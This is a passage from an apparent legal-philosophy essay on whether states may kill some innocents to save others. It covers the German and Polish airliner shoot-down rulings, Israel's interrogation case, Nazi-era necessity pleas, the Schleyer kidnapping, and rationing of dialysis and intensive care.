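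The court added that officials would rarely have reliable facts about a hijacking, but the dignity argument does not seem to depend on that uncertainty. It also does not depend on how many people are on board or on the ground. The object formula forbids shooting down a hijacked plane with one flight attendant on board heading for a full football stadium, just as it forbids shooting down one with 150 passengers heading for 1,000 office workers.

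### Five arguments the court rejected

Some supporters of the statute argued that anyone who boards an aircraft consents to the state shooting it down in an emergency. The court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". It was surely right about real passengers, who have probably never considered that the state might shoot down their plane.

The court did not discuss a better version of the argument. Suppose the 1,150 people in the minister's case had to agree on a rule before learning who would be in the aircraft and who would be in the building. At a 20% probability of attack, each would have a 20% chance of dying if the minister waits and about a 13% chance if she shoots, so each would have a reason to prefer shooting. But having a reason to agree doesn't mean that they did agree, and a passenger already on the aircraft faces certain death from the missile and only a 20% risk without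 it.

The claim that the passengers are doomed anyway is harder to answer. The court replied that the constitution protects life and dignity equally, however long a person has left. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a life with ten minutes left is worth less. It is less convincing against Tamblyn's version of the claim, that some people should live rather than none. Tamblyn can accept that all the lives are equally valuable and still point out that the passengers lose a few minutes if the minister shoots, while the office workers lose decades if she doesn't.

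The court's other reply was that officials usually can't know that the passengers are doomed. The man over Frankfurt landed safely, and on 11 September passengers on the fourth aircraft may have forced a change of course, although everyone on board died. This is a strong argument about real hijackings, but it doesn't apply in the rare case where the facts are clear, such as Brooke's aircraft with nobody at the controls and its fuel running out. In that case the court can rely only on its principle, and English and German law may well differ.

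Others said that the passengers had become part of the weapon and had to accept being treated as such. The judges were rightly scathing about this, because a hostage contributes nothing to the attack. By contrast, when Lord Justice Ward compared Mary to a boy with a gun, he could say that her body was draining Jodie's. Everyone agrees that the aircraft is a weapon, but the argument also assumes that the state may destroy a weapon with innocent people inside it, which is the point in dispute.

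The court left open whether citizens have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community. It said that such a duty, if it existed, could apply only to attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, whereas section 14(3) concerned accidents and crimes, which might be the work of a disturbed individual. In the court's view, even a politically motivated hijacking would not threaten the state's existence.

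This settled the statute's validity, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the judgment. If shooting down innocent passengers denies their worth as human beings, it is hard to see why a larger threat should change that. Comparing the passengers to soldiers, whom the state may order into mortal danger, does not resolve the difficulty, because an army that sends a soldier into danger does not itself kill him. By leaving the question open, the judges allowed that their absolute rule might have an exception.

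Finally, Otto Schily, then the interior minister, and others relied on the state's duty to protect the people on the ground. The court answered that the state has wide discretion in how it protects people but may use only means that the constitution allows, even when only one effective means is left. The state also owes protection to the passengers, and shooting down the plane would both fail to protect them and attack them.

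The reply is logically sound, because a duty to protect people doesn't entitle the state to use forbidden means. But it works only if the dignity argument has already shown that shooting down the plane is forbidden, so it gives no further reason to anyone who doubts that argument. Lepsius was astonished at how little the court said about the duty to protect. He thought one "could not imagine a better case" for clarifying it, and took the judges' silence as a sign that the whole doctrine was dying.

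### What the court allowed and what it left open

The dignity objection does not apply if the aircraft is unmanned or carries only people who mean to use it as a weapon. In the court's view, a state that shoots at attackers treats them as persons rather than objects, because it holds them responsible for their choices. They can also save themselves at any moment by turning away or landing. If they are wrongly suspected, they can easily show it when a fighter jet warns them. Passengers can do neither, because they are not flying the aircraft.

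Under the German ruling, whether the state may shoot down a plane depends on whether anyone other than the attackers is on board. The court applied the usual proportionality test to an aircraft carrying only attackers and found that shooting it down would pass. It added that the state must also consider people under the flight path, and that the armed forces should not fire if debris is certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area. The court still struck down all of section 14(3) in 2006, because the judges thought that parliament had no power to pass it.

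The judges did not decide whether a minister who orders the plane shot down anyway, or a pilot who obeys, would be criminally liable. They also left open what the state may do in war, or against an attack actually aimed at destroying the state.

### The rulings of 2012 and 2013

The states of Bavaria and Hesse had also challenged the Act, and their case went to the court's other panel, the Second Senate. That panel disagreed with parts of the 2006 judgment, so the two senates had to decide together. On 3 July 2012 they ruled on questions about parliament's powers and the use of the army (Federal Constitutional Court, 2012). The dignity holding was not among those questions, and the court did not change it.

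It did change the rule about weapons. The armed forces may now use military weapons inside Germany to deal with a particularly grave accident, including one that somebody causes on purpose. The conditions are strict:

- The event must be on a catastrophic scale, and violence from a demonstrating crowd does not count.
- It must already be under way, with catastrophic harm about to follow in all probability.
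- Military force must be the last resort.

The court also found that the federal parliament could pass such rules under its power over air transport, so the 2006 objection to parliament's powers no longer applied. But it confirmed that in an emergency affecting more than one federal state, only the whole cabinet may send in the armed forces, however urgent the case. The cabinet may not delegate that decision to a single minister.

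Justice Gaier dissented on the use of military weapons. He agreed that the cabinet must decide, and thought this showed that the legislators who wrote the 1968 emergency rules had never intended to allow such weapons. He called it "simply dysfunctional" to leave the decision about a hijacked aircraft to a cabinet, because cabinets are slow and there is very little time. He also pointed out that the government had sought a constitutional amendment on military force after 2006 but couldn't find the votes. In his view, the court had now made the amendment itself. The majority had answers about wording and legislative history, but his practical point is hard to dismiss. If the emergency crosses a state border and the cabinet hasn't decided, a minister with four minutes to act may not lawfully send fighters to fire even a warning shot.

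The Second Senate applied these answers in March 2013. It struck down the defence minister's power to decide alone in urgent cases affecting more than one federal state, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013). It upheld the powers to divert an aircraft, force it to land, threaten it and fire warning shots. Section 14(3) stayed void. DW's *Military means on German soil* (2012) reported that the 2012 ruling "would still not allow planes hijacked by terrorists to be shot down".

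### Poland, and countries that allow it

Poland had a similar law. Article 122a of its Aviation Law, added by an amendment of 2 July 2004, allowed the destruction of a hijacked civil aircraft, even with passengers on board, if state security required it (Kulesza, *Zestrzelenie samolotu typu renegade a poszanowanie podstawowych praw człowieka*, 2008). The First President of the Supreme Court asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the article, and on 30 September 2008 five judges struck it down without dissent (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z 30 września 2008 r., K 44/07*, 2008).

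Much of the Tribunal's reasoning follows the German judgment. It held that the law turned passengers into objects of a rescue operation, and it rejected arguments based on the passengers' tacit consent, their being part of the weapon, and the duty to protect people on the ground. It had fewer doubts about shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers, who would die in a fight they had started.

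Other parts of the Tribunal's reasoning are its own. It found the law too vague, since "state security" and "actions contrary to law" might cover smuggling. It held that the state may limit the protection of one person's life only where that protection clearly cannot be reconciled with other people's equivalent rights, and never for the sake of property, public morals or the environment. Estimates of flight times and the air force's reaction times showed that on most approaches to Polish airports there would be no time to make and carry out a proper decision. The Tribunal also noted that the danger to people on the ground is nearly always hypothetical, while the death of everyone on board is practically certain. It added that a hijacking is partly the state's own failure to keep passengers safe, and that this failure does not justify letting the state kill them.

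The Polish ruling goes further than the German one on war. The German judges left war and attacks on the state's existence aside, whereas the Trybunał Konstytucyjny noted that Poland's constitution protects life and dignity from restriction even under martial law. But four weeks later it told parliament that another statute, on protecting the state border, still dealt with the destruction of foreign civil aircraft and needed attention. And although the tribunal refused to let parliament authorise the killing of passengers, it did not rule out a defence for an official who killed them. According to *Trybunał Konstytucyjny a terroryzm*, an analysis of the ruling, it remarked that officials could still respond to a hijacking without Article 122a, pleading necessity if there were innocent people on board and self-defence if there were only bombers.

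Courts in Germany and Poland have rejected a power that governments elsewhere regard as an ordinary part of air defence. Under Russia's 2006 counter-terrorism law, the armed forces must destroy a hijacked aircraft in flight if every attempt to make it land has failed and there is a real danger of deaths or an environmental disaster. The Polish judges would have objected to the environmental ground even if they had accepted the danger of deaths as a ground. India's government adopted a policy in 2005 that allows the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers are using it as a missile. In the United States, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot on 11 September 2001, but commanders did not pass the order on to the pilots circling over New York and Washington.

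### The people on the ground

Even if the minister is 99% sure of an attack, evacuation is impossible, and the passengers have almost no chance of surviving, the German rule still forbids shooting down the plane. An office worker in the target building might reasonably ask whether the state respects her dignity if it could save her but doesn't.

According to the court, the state must do everything lawful to save the office worker in the building. That includes airport security, warning shots and clearing the building, but in this case those measures aren't enough. Lepsius describes the result as denying parliament the right to make "tragic choices" in advance. He broadly approves, because he thinks legislators after 2001 had stopped taking individual rights seriously. That is a reason to distrust parliaments in general, but it doesn't address the office worker's own individual right to life.

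Her complaint is stronger if the difference between killing and letting die does not apply to governments. The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made this argument about the death penalty in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). If each execution deters several murders, they argued, a government that refuses to execute anyone has chosen a policy under which more innocent people die. A private person may be able to say that she did nothing, but a government always has some policy, and it shares responsibility for the deaths that follow from what it chooses to forbid, permit and police. On this view, a minister who waits instead of ordering the plane shot down has also chosen who will die.

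Part of this is clearly right. The state runs the radar and keeps the fighters on alert, and a minister who tells the pilot to hold fire has made a decision that voters may hold her to account for. German law already accepts that a state can do wrong by failing to act, because it gives the state a duty to protect. But it doesn't follow that failing to save is as bad as killing. If it were, a health ministry could kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five others. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that such a policy would terrify people and lead to more deaths than it prevented. But most people would probably think the killing wrong even if nobody ever found out about it.

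The distinction between killing people and failing to rescue them also matters especially for governments, because they have armies and police forces and can make their own killings legal. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) held that the constitution's protection of life rules out the death penalty and any other arrangement for state bodies to kill people deliberately. A state that may kill innocent people whenever its forecasts favour it is much more dangerous than one that sometimes fails to rescue people. The criticism therefore shows that waiting is a choice, but not that it is morally equal to shooting. The hardest case for the German rule is still the one in which the passengers have only minutes to live whatever the minister does, because the rule then protects very little and stops the state from saving a great many others.

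### How audiences voted

Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015) puts a fighter pilot, Lars Koch, on trial. Against orders, he shot down an airliner with 164 people on board because a hijacker was steering it towards a stadium with 70,000 spectators. The audience votes on the verdict. When television channels in Germany, Austria and Switzerland showed a film version in October 2016, about 87% of the German viewers who voted acquitted him, as did 84% of the Swiss. Theatre audiences in Germany have been more divided, with roughly 60% for acquittal.

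These figures are poor evidence of what the public thinks about the law. The voters had chosen to watch the play and vote, and they had just spent an evening with a sympathetic defendant. The script removes most of the doubt about what the hijacker intended and sets the ratio of lives saved to lives lost at more than 400 to one. The voters were also judging a man rather than a statute. An excuse is enough for an acquittal, so a viewer could vote to acquit Koch and still agree with the 2006 judgment that parliament may not permit such killings in advance. At most, the votes suggest many people would be reluctant to punish the pilot.

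### The 2026 amendment

Twenty years after the judgment, parliament again gave the armed forces a power to shoot, this time at drones. The federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed a new section 15a in its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), citing a sharp rise in drone sightings over power stations and other critical sites since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The armed forces may use weapons, or other means such as jammers, against unmanned aircraft to prevent a particularly grave accident, but they must still choose a proportionate measure.

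According to the official reasons for the draft, force should be possible when someone apparently means to use the drone against human life or a critical facility and nothing else can avert the danger. Neither condition appears in the text of section 15a. A court would probably read at least the last-resort requirement into it, because the 2012 ruling requires it.

The amendment also changes who decides. In an emergency within one federal state, the defence minister used to decide in consultation with the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides at that state's request and only has to inform the interior ministry. According to the federal government, the wording changed from "minister" to "ministry" so that the minister can delegate the decision within the ministry, along the military chain of command, because drones leave so little time.

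This part of the amendment covers any deployment of the armed forces under the Act in an emergency within one state, not just deployments against drones. In principle, an officer could therefore also decide to send fighters after an airliner, though only to divert it, force it to land or warn it. If the emergency affects several states, the cabinet must still decide. That could be awkward, because one danger the government described was a series of drone attacks in different places at almost the same time.

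The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the draft unchanged on 26 February 2026 (Bundestag, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026). The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it, as did the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). The Bundesrat, the upper house, let it through on 6 March without asking for a mediation committee (Bundesrat, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026).

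The opposition's objections were about the army and the police rather than dignity. According to the Bundestag home affairs committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the Left party said that section 15a clearly exceeded the constitution's limits on using the army at home, and that shooting down a drone full of chemicals would not remove the danger. The Greens complained that the law changed almost nothing and left unclear who was responsible for stopping drones. Lawyers were still arguing in May about drones that only take photographs. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) argues for leaving military sites to the army and civilian ones to the police of the federal states.

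The dignity question does not arise for most drones, because nobody is on board. But the word "unmanned" may cause problems later, because European Union aviation law defines an unmanned aircraft as one that flies without a pilot on board. A pilotless air taxi would fit that definition even with four passengers inside. If hackers steered one towards a crowd, section 15a might seem to allow the armed forces to shoot it down. The 2006 judgment would not allow this, because the court accepted force against unmanned aircraft on the assumption that they had no innocent people in them.

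## Permission in advance and excuse afterwards

When the German court struck down the power to shoot in section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act in 2006, it left open whether to punish a minister who gave the order anyway. A legal system can refuse to authorise a kind of act and still spare a person who commits it in an emergency. It refuses standing authority, which is a general permission, given in advance, to do a certain kind of act whenever stated conditions are met. Section 14(3) gave such a permission. Any leniency comes later, when a court or a government looks at what one person did.

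### Israel's interrogators

Israel's Supreme Court explained the difference in a case about force during interrogation. The General Security Service (GSS), the country's internal security agency, questioned some suspects under directives that allowed "moderate physical pressure" when lives were immediately at risk. Interrogators shook suspects violently by the upper body and tied them for long periods to a low, tilted chair, with a sack over the head and loud music playing. One man died after interrogators shook him, and the state attributed his death to an extremely rare complication.

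Nine judges heard seven petitions against these methods in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). The state relied on the necessity defence in Israeli criminal law, which spares a person criminal liability for doing something immediately necessary to save a life from serious danger when there is no other way. The state argued that if a suspect knows where a bomb is and will not say, an interrogator who forces the answer out of him commits no crime and does something society should encourage. It concluded that the interrogator's superiors may tell him in advance when the conditions for using force are met.

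The court's president, Aharon Barak, was prepared to accept the first part of this argument. An interrogator on trial could plead necessity in a suitable case, even if the bomb would not explode for days or weeks, provided the danger was certain to materialise and nothing else could prevent it. But Barak denied that this defence gave anyone the power to use force. Necessity, he wrote, concerns one person's "improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", whereas administrative authority depends on general criteria set in advance. Only a statute can permit officials to infringe someone's rights, and a defence that spares an official from punishment is not such a statute. Parliament had also not considered the ethics of forceful interrogation when it enacted the defence.

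The directives were therefore unlawful. An interrogator who followed them exceeded his powers, although he might still escape conviction.

The German judges held that no body could give permission, while Barak's main objection was that the wrong body had given it. He said that Israel's parliament, the Knesset, could pass a law allowing interrogators to use physical force if the law satisfied the country's Basic Law on human dignity. An interrogator would then have a justification, because the law authorised his act. This position is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in which Barak called the bans on torture and on cruel or degrading treatment absolute.

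Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but could not accept that the state should be helpless in a ticking-bomb emergency. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which the GSS could use exceptional methods in such emergencies with the Attorney-General's explicit approval. He admitted that this approval would not make an illegal act legal. None of the other eight judges supported the suspension.

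### Mercy in England, necessity in Poland

English law reached a similar position in 1884 by a different route. The judges who convicted Dudley and Stephens sentenced them to death, the fixed penalty for murder, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. Lord Coleridge had said in his judgment that judges must sometimes lay down rules they could not follow themselves, and that the sovereign could show mercy if the law was too severe.

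Holmes, the seaman from the *William Brown*, had also got six months, but the ruling in his case meant that a sailor could argue that the law allowed him to kill. An English sailor after *Dudley* could only hope for mercy, which the government did not have to grant.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal also separated permission from excuse when it remarked that officials could still plead necessity without Article 122a. According to Szczepański (2012), in *The Constitutional Tribunal and terrorism*, the Tribunal objected to the article because a direct provision letting the state kill its own citizens has no place in Polish law. The Tribunal was reviewing a statute rather than trying a minister, so its remark does not guarantee that a criminal court would accept the plea. *Law and philosophy in the face of terrorism* (2019), a paper on the same ruling, proposes that the public should hold officials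 morally accountable for such choices, even if they lose office as a result.

### Doctors who helped select the victims

Two administrators of the Nazi programme of killing psychiatric patients were convicted of complicity in 70,273 deaths, according to *Confronting the “Good Death”*, a history of the trials (Bryant, 2005). Several doctors and officials who had helped choose or transfer patients told post-war courts that they had stayed in their posts to save as many as they could. They said that if they had resigned, more obedient people would have replaced them and more patients would have died.

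A jury court in Münster acquitted three doctors who had taken part in the killing of about 1,000 people. They had kept some patients off the lists, and the court accepted a plea of "extra-statutory necessity", which appears in no code. The Supreme Court for the British Zone of occupied Germany rejected this reasoning. It held that human lives are of equal value, so the doctors could not justify some deaths by pointing to the patients they had saved.

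But the Supreme Court also allowed the doctors a personal exemption from punishment, on conditions that the jury court still had to check. A doctor had to have disapproved of the killings and taken part only to prevent, disrupt and limit them as far as he could. This account comes from *Der Prozeß der weiteren Rehabilitierung und offenen Wiedereingliederung der Kriegsverbrecher* (1955), an East German law journal article that attacked the ruling as a favour to war criminals, though the conditions it reports are stricter than that attack suggests.

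Other courts were less careful. In the province of Hannover, an official named Andreae gave three hospital directors lists of 200 patients each and told them to select 120 from each list for transfer. He also negotiated exemptions with Berlin for wounded veterans, patients who could work and some others. The trial court estimated that about 1,500 patients died, roughly a fifth of those in the province's institutions. It acquitted Andreae and two other officials because of their conflict of duties, and called their actions "morally justified".

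Bryant finds this reasoning confused. The officials had a legal duty not to help kill their patients, but it is hard to see what legal duty required them to stay. Monks at a hospital in Württemberg had resigned in protest without breaking any law. A pastor replied at the trial that more of the monks' patients died as a result. That may have been a moral reason to stay, but it did not create the legal duty the defence needed. The evidence was also weak, because much of it came from the defendants and colleagues who had faced similar charges.

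In December 1953 a Cologne court went further and acquitted Alfred Leu, a doctor who had himself taken part in killing patients, on the ground that he had joined the programme only to oppose it from within. Bryant links such verdicts to West Germany's wish to put the Nazi past behind it and recover its sovereignty.

The British Zone court had tried to keep the killings unlawful while sparing individuals who could show their intentions and actions. In Hannover, that leniency became approval. These cases also fit poorly with Barak's account of necessity as an improvised reaction, because the officials worked for months from lists and categories of exemption.

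### Jung's announcement

In September 2007 Germany's defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would have a hijacked aircraft shot down despite the 2006 judgment. "If there were no other way, I would give the order," he told the magazine *Focus*, as quoted in DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007). He wanted parliament to clarify the constitution, but the governing parties could not agree on how. Until they did, he would rely on extra-statutory necessity, the same plea the Münster court had accepted from the doctors.

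Dieter Wiefelspütz, a Social Democrat whose party was in coalition with Jung's, accused him of openly counting on a breach of the constitution. Burkhard Hirsch, a liberal and former vice-president of parliament, said that no minister in the Federal Republic had ever announced before that he would ignore the constitutional court and order a crime. Jung's own party backed him. Bernhard Gertz, head of the armed forces association, urged pilots to refuse such an order and warned that anyone who obeyed would face a manslaughter charge, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Minister ready to shoot down hijacked planes* (2007).

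Jung told *Focus* that he and the air force's leaders had decided that only pilots willing to carry out the order should fly. When the Greens asked about this in parliament, the federal government replied that neither the minister nor any other superior had questioned pilots about their willingness or ordered such questioning (Bundesregierung, 2008). On whether soldiers would have to obey an order to shoot, the government answered only that the minister "gives only lawful orders". That avoided the question, because the dispute was about whether this order would be lawful.

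The liberals moved to censure Jung for his remarks. The motion failed on 11 October 2007 by 404 votes to 149, with six abstentions, according to the Bundestag's *Namentliche Abstimmung Nr. 2* (2007). Wiefelspütz and most of his party voted against it.

Jung was trying to use an excuse as permission. On Barak's reasoning, a minister who announces what he will do, and arranges for willing pilots to be on duty, has issued a directive without statutory authority and is no longer improvising. In his favour, Jung did ask for a statute, and voters may prefer a minister who tells them what he would do to one who does not.

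The *Mail & Guardian* reported that 70% of Germans opposed shooting down passenger planes. The later votes to acquit von Schirach's fictional pilot are compatible with this, because voters were deciding whether to punish him, not whether to give the state the power to shoot planes down.

### Why forbid an act and then forgive it?

The usual argument for the distinction is that permission in advance encourages officials to use it, while the possibility of an excuse afterwards does not. Once a statute lets the air force shoot down airliners, officers train for it and lawyers write checklists. The official on duty then asks whether the case meets the conditions, which is an easier question than whether to kill 150 people. Officials may also come to read the conditions more broadly. Israel's government told the court that interrogators used force only as a last resort in extreme cases, while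 some petitioners said that interrogators also used it in cases with no ticking bomb.

Nobody can safely rely on being excused afterwards, so a minister who might go to prison will want to be much surer of the facts than one who only has to satisfy a statute. A court can examine the minister's decision without endorsing similar decisions in future. Even if the court excuses her, the passengers' families can still say that the state acted unlawfully.

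All this assumes that officials do not expect leniency, but they can learn from past judgments when to expect it. If courts always excuse a certain kind of act, the excuse becomes a permission that no parliament voted for. Barak said that the Attorney-General could issue guidelines on when interrogators who plead necessity should not stand trial. An interrogator who had read them would know roughly what he could do without being prosecuted. The deterrent works only if punishment remains a real possibility, which is hard on an official who acted well.

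Another objection is that officials have no guidance. Barak quoted the Israeli scholars Kremnitzer and Segev, who argue that necessity exists because nobody can write accurate rules for unexpected emergencies. If the circumstances are known and may recur, they see no reason not to set out carefully considered, uniform rules in advance. Barak used this against the GSS directives, but it also supports passing a statute. Since 2001 every government has known that hijackers may use an airliner as a weapon. By Kremnitzer and Segev's reasoning, parliaments should legislate for this, but the German and Polish courts forbid them to do so where innocent passengers are on board.

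German politicians raised this problem soon after the 2006 judgment, in a discussion reported by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union in *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*. Binninger said that the law could no longer regulate shoot-downs and that the country might have to watch an aircraft fly into a building. Hofmann still wanted a statute. He opposed relying on the ordinary defence of acting to protect others because it would leave the responsibility with the fighter pilot.

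The distinction also depends on someone being willing to break the law. If the passengers really are doomed and 1,000 people are in the building, a scrupulous minister obeys the law, and the passengers and the people in the building all die. A minister who gives the order may be braver, but he may also be more careless, or confident that his party will protect him, and a state that relies on lawbreaking has no control over which kind of minister does it.

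This is a bigger problem for aircraft than for interrogations. An interrogator can act and answer for it alone, but a minister needs a pilot, controllers and a working chain of command within minutes, and if she has only an excuse, each of them needs one too. The more she can count on them, the closer she comes to the standing arrangement that the court prohibited. The distinction still seems worth keeping where mistakes are likely and the victims are innocent, but it makes a rescue less likely in the rare case where nearly everyone would want one.

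### A programmed rule as permission in advance

None of these courts ruled on software, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning. Designers who program a system to recommend shooting whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 13% choose that rule before any hijacking has happened. The rule then applies to every future case that meets the condition, including cases the designers never imagined. In this respect it is more like the GSS directives than like one interrogator's desperate act.

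The difference is easier to see over repeated cases. Suppose there are ten hijackings like the one in the minister's case, each with a 20% probability of attack. If the estimates are accurate, about two aircraft are heading for a building and eight would land safely. Following the recommendation every time kills 1,500 people on board, about 1,200 of whom would otherwise have lived, and saves about 2,000 people in the buildings. The rule therefore saves about 800 lives overall. But a minister facing one aircraft can hope that it is heading for a building, while whoever approves the rule knows that it will probably kill hundreds of people who would have landed safely.

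The grounds for leniency do not apply to a rule either. The British Zone court asked whether a particular doctor had disapproved of the killings and tried to obstruct them. Coleridge left mercy to the Crown, which could consider the men and their ordeal. A threshold has no motives to examine, and it cannot be deterred by the risk of punishment, which is supposed to make excuses safer than permissions. If the comparison with standing authority is right, the ministry that installs the rule cannot rely on necessity as its legal basis. It would need a statute, and in Germany and Poland no statute could authorise shooting down a plane with innocent passengers.

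The best reply is that a recommendation does not give anyone legal permission. The minister still decides, can still be prosecuted, and must make any plea of necessity herself. A government lawyer could write a memo in advance about when courts are likely to accept that plea, and nobody would call the memo a power to kill. Barak even accepted advance guidelines on prosecution. A modern system may also use hundreds of details about the particular flight, which makes it look more like a fast, experienced adviser than a fixed rule.

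This reply has some force, but the GSS directives also left room for decision. Interrogators had to assess each case, look for alternatives and get permission from senior officers, whom the state described as merely "instructing and guiding" them. The court still held that the government needed a statute. Even if a system considers more details, someone must still decide in advance how it should weigh the passengers' deaths against the other deaths. The reply works better for a system that only estimates the probability of an attack, since such a system contains no rule about when to kill the passengers.

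## Letting some die: the duty to protect and scarce treatment

Suppose the minister holds fire and the hijackers fly into the building. The families of the 1,000 office workers could sue the state for failing to protect them, but their case would be much weaker than the passengers' families would have had if she had fired. Judges are willing to tell a government whom it may not kill, but they seldom tell it whom it must save, because it can usually protect people in several ways and can't afford all of them.

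### The Schleyer kidnapping

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a far-left terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns-Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, and murdered the men escorting him. The kidnappers threatened to kill him too unless the government released eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. Schleyer's son, acting for his father, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the federal government and four state governments to comply. The judges heard the case in private on 15 October and refused the request the next day.

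The Federal Constitutional Court accepted much of the principle behind the application in *The limits of constitutional review in cases of terrorist ransom demands* (1977). The state must protect every human life, above all against unlawful attacks by others. It normally chooses the means, but if only one can protect a life effectively, the state may have to use it. Schleyer's case looks like an obvious example, because the police had searched for nearly six weeks without finding him.

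The court disagreed, partly because kidnappings vary too much for anyone to fix the right response in advance. The state also has to protect its citizens as a group, and if the constitution dictated the response, terrorists could predict it. The right to equal treatment did not help Schleyer either. Two years earlier the authorities had freed five prisoners in exchange for Peter Lorenz, a Berlin politician, but the judges held that the government did not have to handle every kidnapping the same way.

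The predictability argument explains why the court would not order the release, but it doesn't show that every fixed policy would be dangerous. A rule of always giving in would encourage more kidnappings, but a rule of never giving in would be just as predictable, which is why some governments announce one. The duty to citizens as a group seems a better reason for the decision. Schleyer was an identified life, the people whom the freed prisoners might later kill were statistical lives, and the judges allowed the government to put the statistical lives first.

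The kidnappers killed Schleyer, and French police found his body on 19 October.

In 2006 the same court relied on the same guarantees of life and dignity to strike down the power to shoot down airliners. It protected the passengers but had not done the same for Schleyer, who was also innocent and in mortal danger. One explanation is that a state can always refrain from killing people, whereas it often can't save one person without endangering another. This difference doesn't make it morally better to let people die, but it does explain why a judge can enforce a ban on killing without taking over the government's job.

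### Dialysis in Durban

Thiagraj Soobramoney was 41 and unemployed, with diabetes, heart disease and kidneys that had failed. Dialysis two or three times a week could prolong his life. When he could no longer pay for private treatment, he applied to the state-run Addington Hospital in Durban. The hospital gave dialysis automatically to patients whose kidneys could recover. It accepted those with incurable kidney failure only if they were fit for a transplant, and Soobramoney's heart disease ruled him out. About 30% of such patients qualified.

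South Africa's constitution guarantees everyone the right to life and provides that no one may be refused emergency medical treatment. Soobramoney relied on both guarantees in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997), but the Constitutional Court unanimously ruled against him. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, took an emergency to be a sudden catastrophe. He contrasted Soobramoney with a man in India who had injured his head falling off a train. Several hospitals had turned that man away, though more than one had room for him. Soobramoney's illness was permanent, so he had only the general right to health care, which the constitution limits to what the state can provide "within its available resources".

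Chaskalson thought the hospital's guidelines helped more patients than the alternative would, and helped them more, since many of those treated would recover or receive a new kidney. He reasoned that the programme would collapse if the hospital accepted everyone in Soobramoney's condition. He wrote that a court should be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith" by the politicians and doctors responsible.

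The hospital had 20 dialysis machines, and each session took six hours including cleaning. Running day and night, the machines could in theory have provided 560 sessions a week. The 85 patients on the programme would have used 255 at three sessions each. Some of the machines were in poor condition, but nurses and money still seem to have been scarcer than machines. Soobramoney made a similar point when he asked the hospital to open for longer hours.

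Chaskalson replied that longer hours would mean paying more staff and wearing out the machines faster. Dialysis twice a week cost about R60,000 per patient per year, and the province expected to overspend its health budget by R700 million. So the shortage resulted partly from budget choices, which the court left to the government. Scott and Alston argue in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context* that the judgment would cause problems if later courts repeated its approach. One danger is that a government could underfund a service and then plead that it had no money for it.

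The ruling did not let hospitals choose patients however they liked. Nobody had argued that Addington's guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital had applied them unfairly. Justice Albie Sachs added that rationing is part of a human-rights approach to health care, and that a hospital without principled criteria might be easier to challenge than one with them. Germany's constitutional court later considered a case about hospitals using criteria that no parliament had approved.

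### Disabled patients and intensive care

In 2020 nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to protect disabled patients in case the pandemic filled the intensive care units. Doctors would then have to triage patients, that is, decide who is treated first, or at all. The complainants feared that doctors would see their disabilities as signs of a poor prognosis and give the beds to others.

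The Basic Law forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the nine complainants feared discrimination by doctors, some of them in private hospitals, so they relied on the state's duty to protect them from discrimination by others. Such cases are usually hard to win, because the court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, has chosen plainly unsuitable measures or has fallen well short of the aim. The office workers' families would probably lose by that test, since Germany has airport security, fighters on alert and plans for diverting aircraft. Eight of the nine complainants in the triage case won, because parliament had passed no effective rule to protect them from discrimination in triage.

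Without a statute, doctors were relying on recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, to compare patients' chances of surviving the acute illness if they received intensive care. The court did not object to that comparison. It was concerned because the recommendations also listed other serious illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects, and referred to a frailty scale that was not designed with disability in mind. A woman who needs help washing and dressing because of an old spinal injury might score as frail on such a scale, even if she is as likely as anyone else to survive pneumonia.

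The court also distinguished short-term survival from life expectancy. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of surviving pneumonia. If they survive, the first can expect to live only five more years because of a disability, and the second can expect thirty. A system that counts years of life would choose the second patient, with 18 expected years against 3. The court ruled this out because people who have, or seem to have, a shorter life expectancy would regularly lose out on treatment. Doctors would be trying to maximise lifespans instead of asking whether a patient would survive the illness.

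The court held that dignity does not stop parliament from setting criteria for distributing scarce treatment. Choosing the patient with the better odds still looks like weighing one life against another, which the court had forbidden in the airliner case, but the judges denied any conflict, reasoning that a patient's odds do not measure the worth of her life.

That distinction doesn't fully separate the two cases, because the minister's system didn't rank anyone's worth either. It counted every passenger and office worker as one. The bigger difference is that a doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to leave one untreated whatever rule she follows, and she attacks neither of them, whereas the minister can avoid killing anyone herself. So the triage ruling supports saving the larger number when the state is handing out help, but it doesn't support killing people to do so.

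The judges left parliament a wide choice of remedies: it could set criteria, require several doctors to decide together, or improve training. They also warned it not to burden hospitals so heavily that patients with disabilities ended up worse protected.

### Section 5c and the order of 2025

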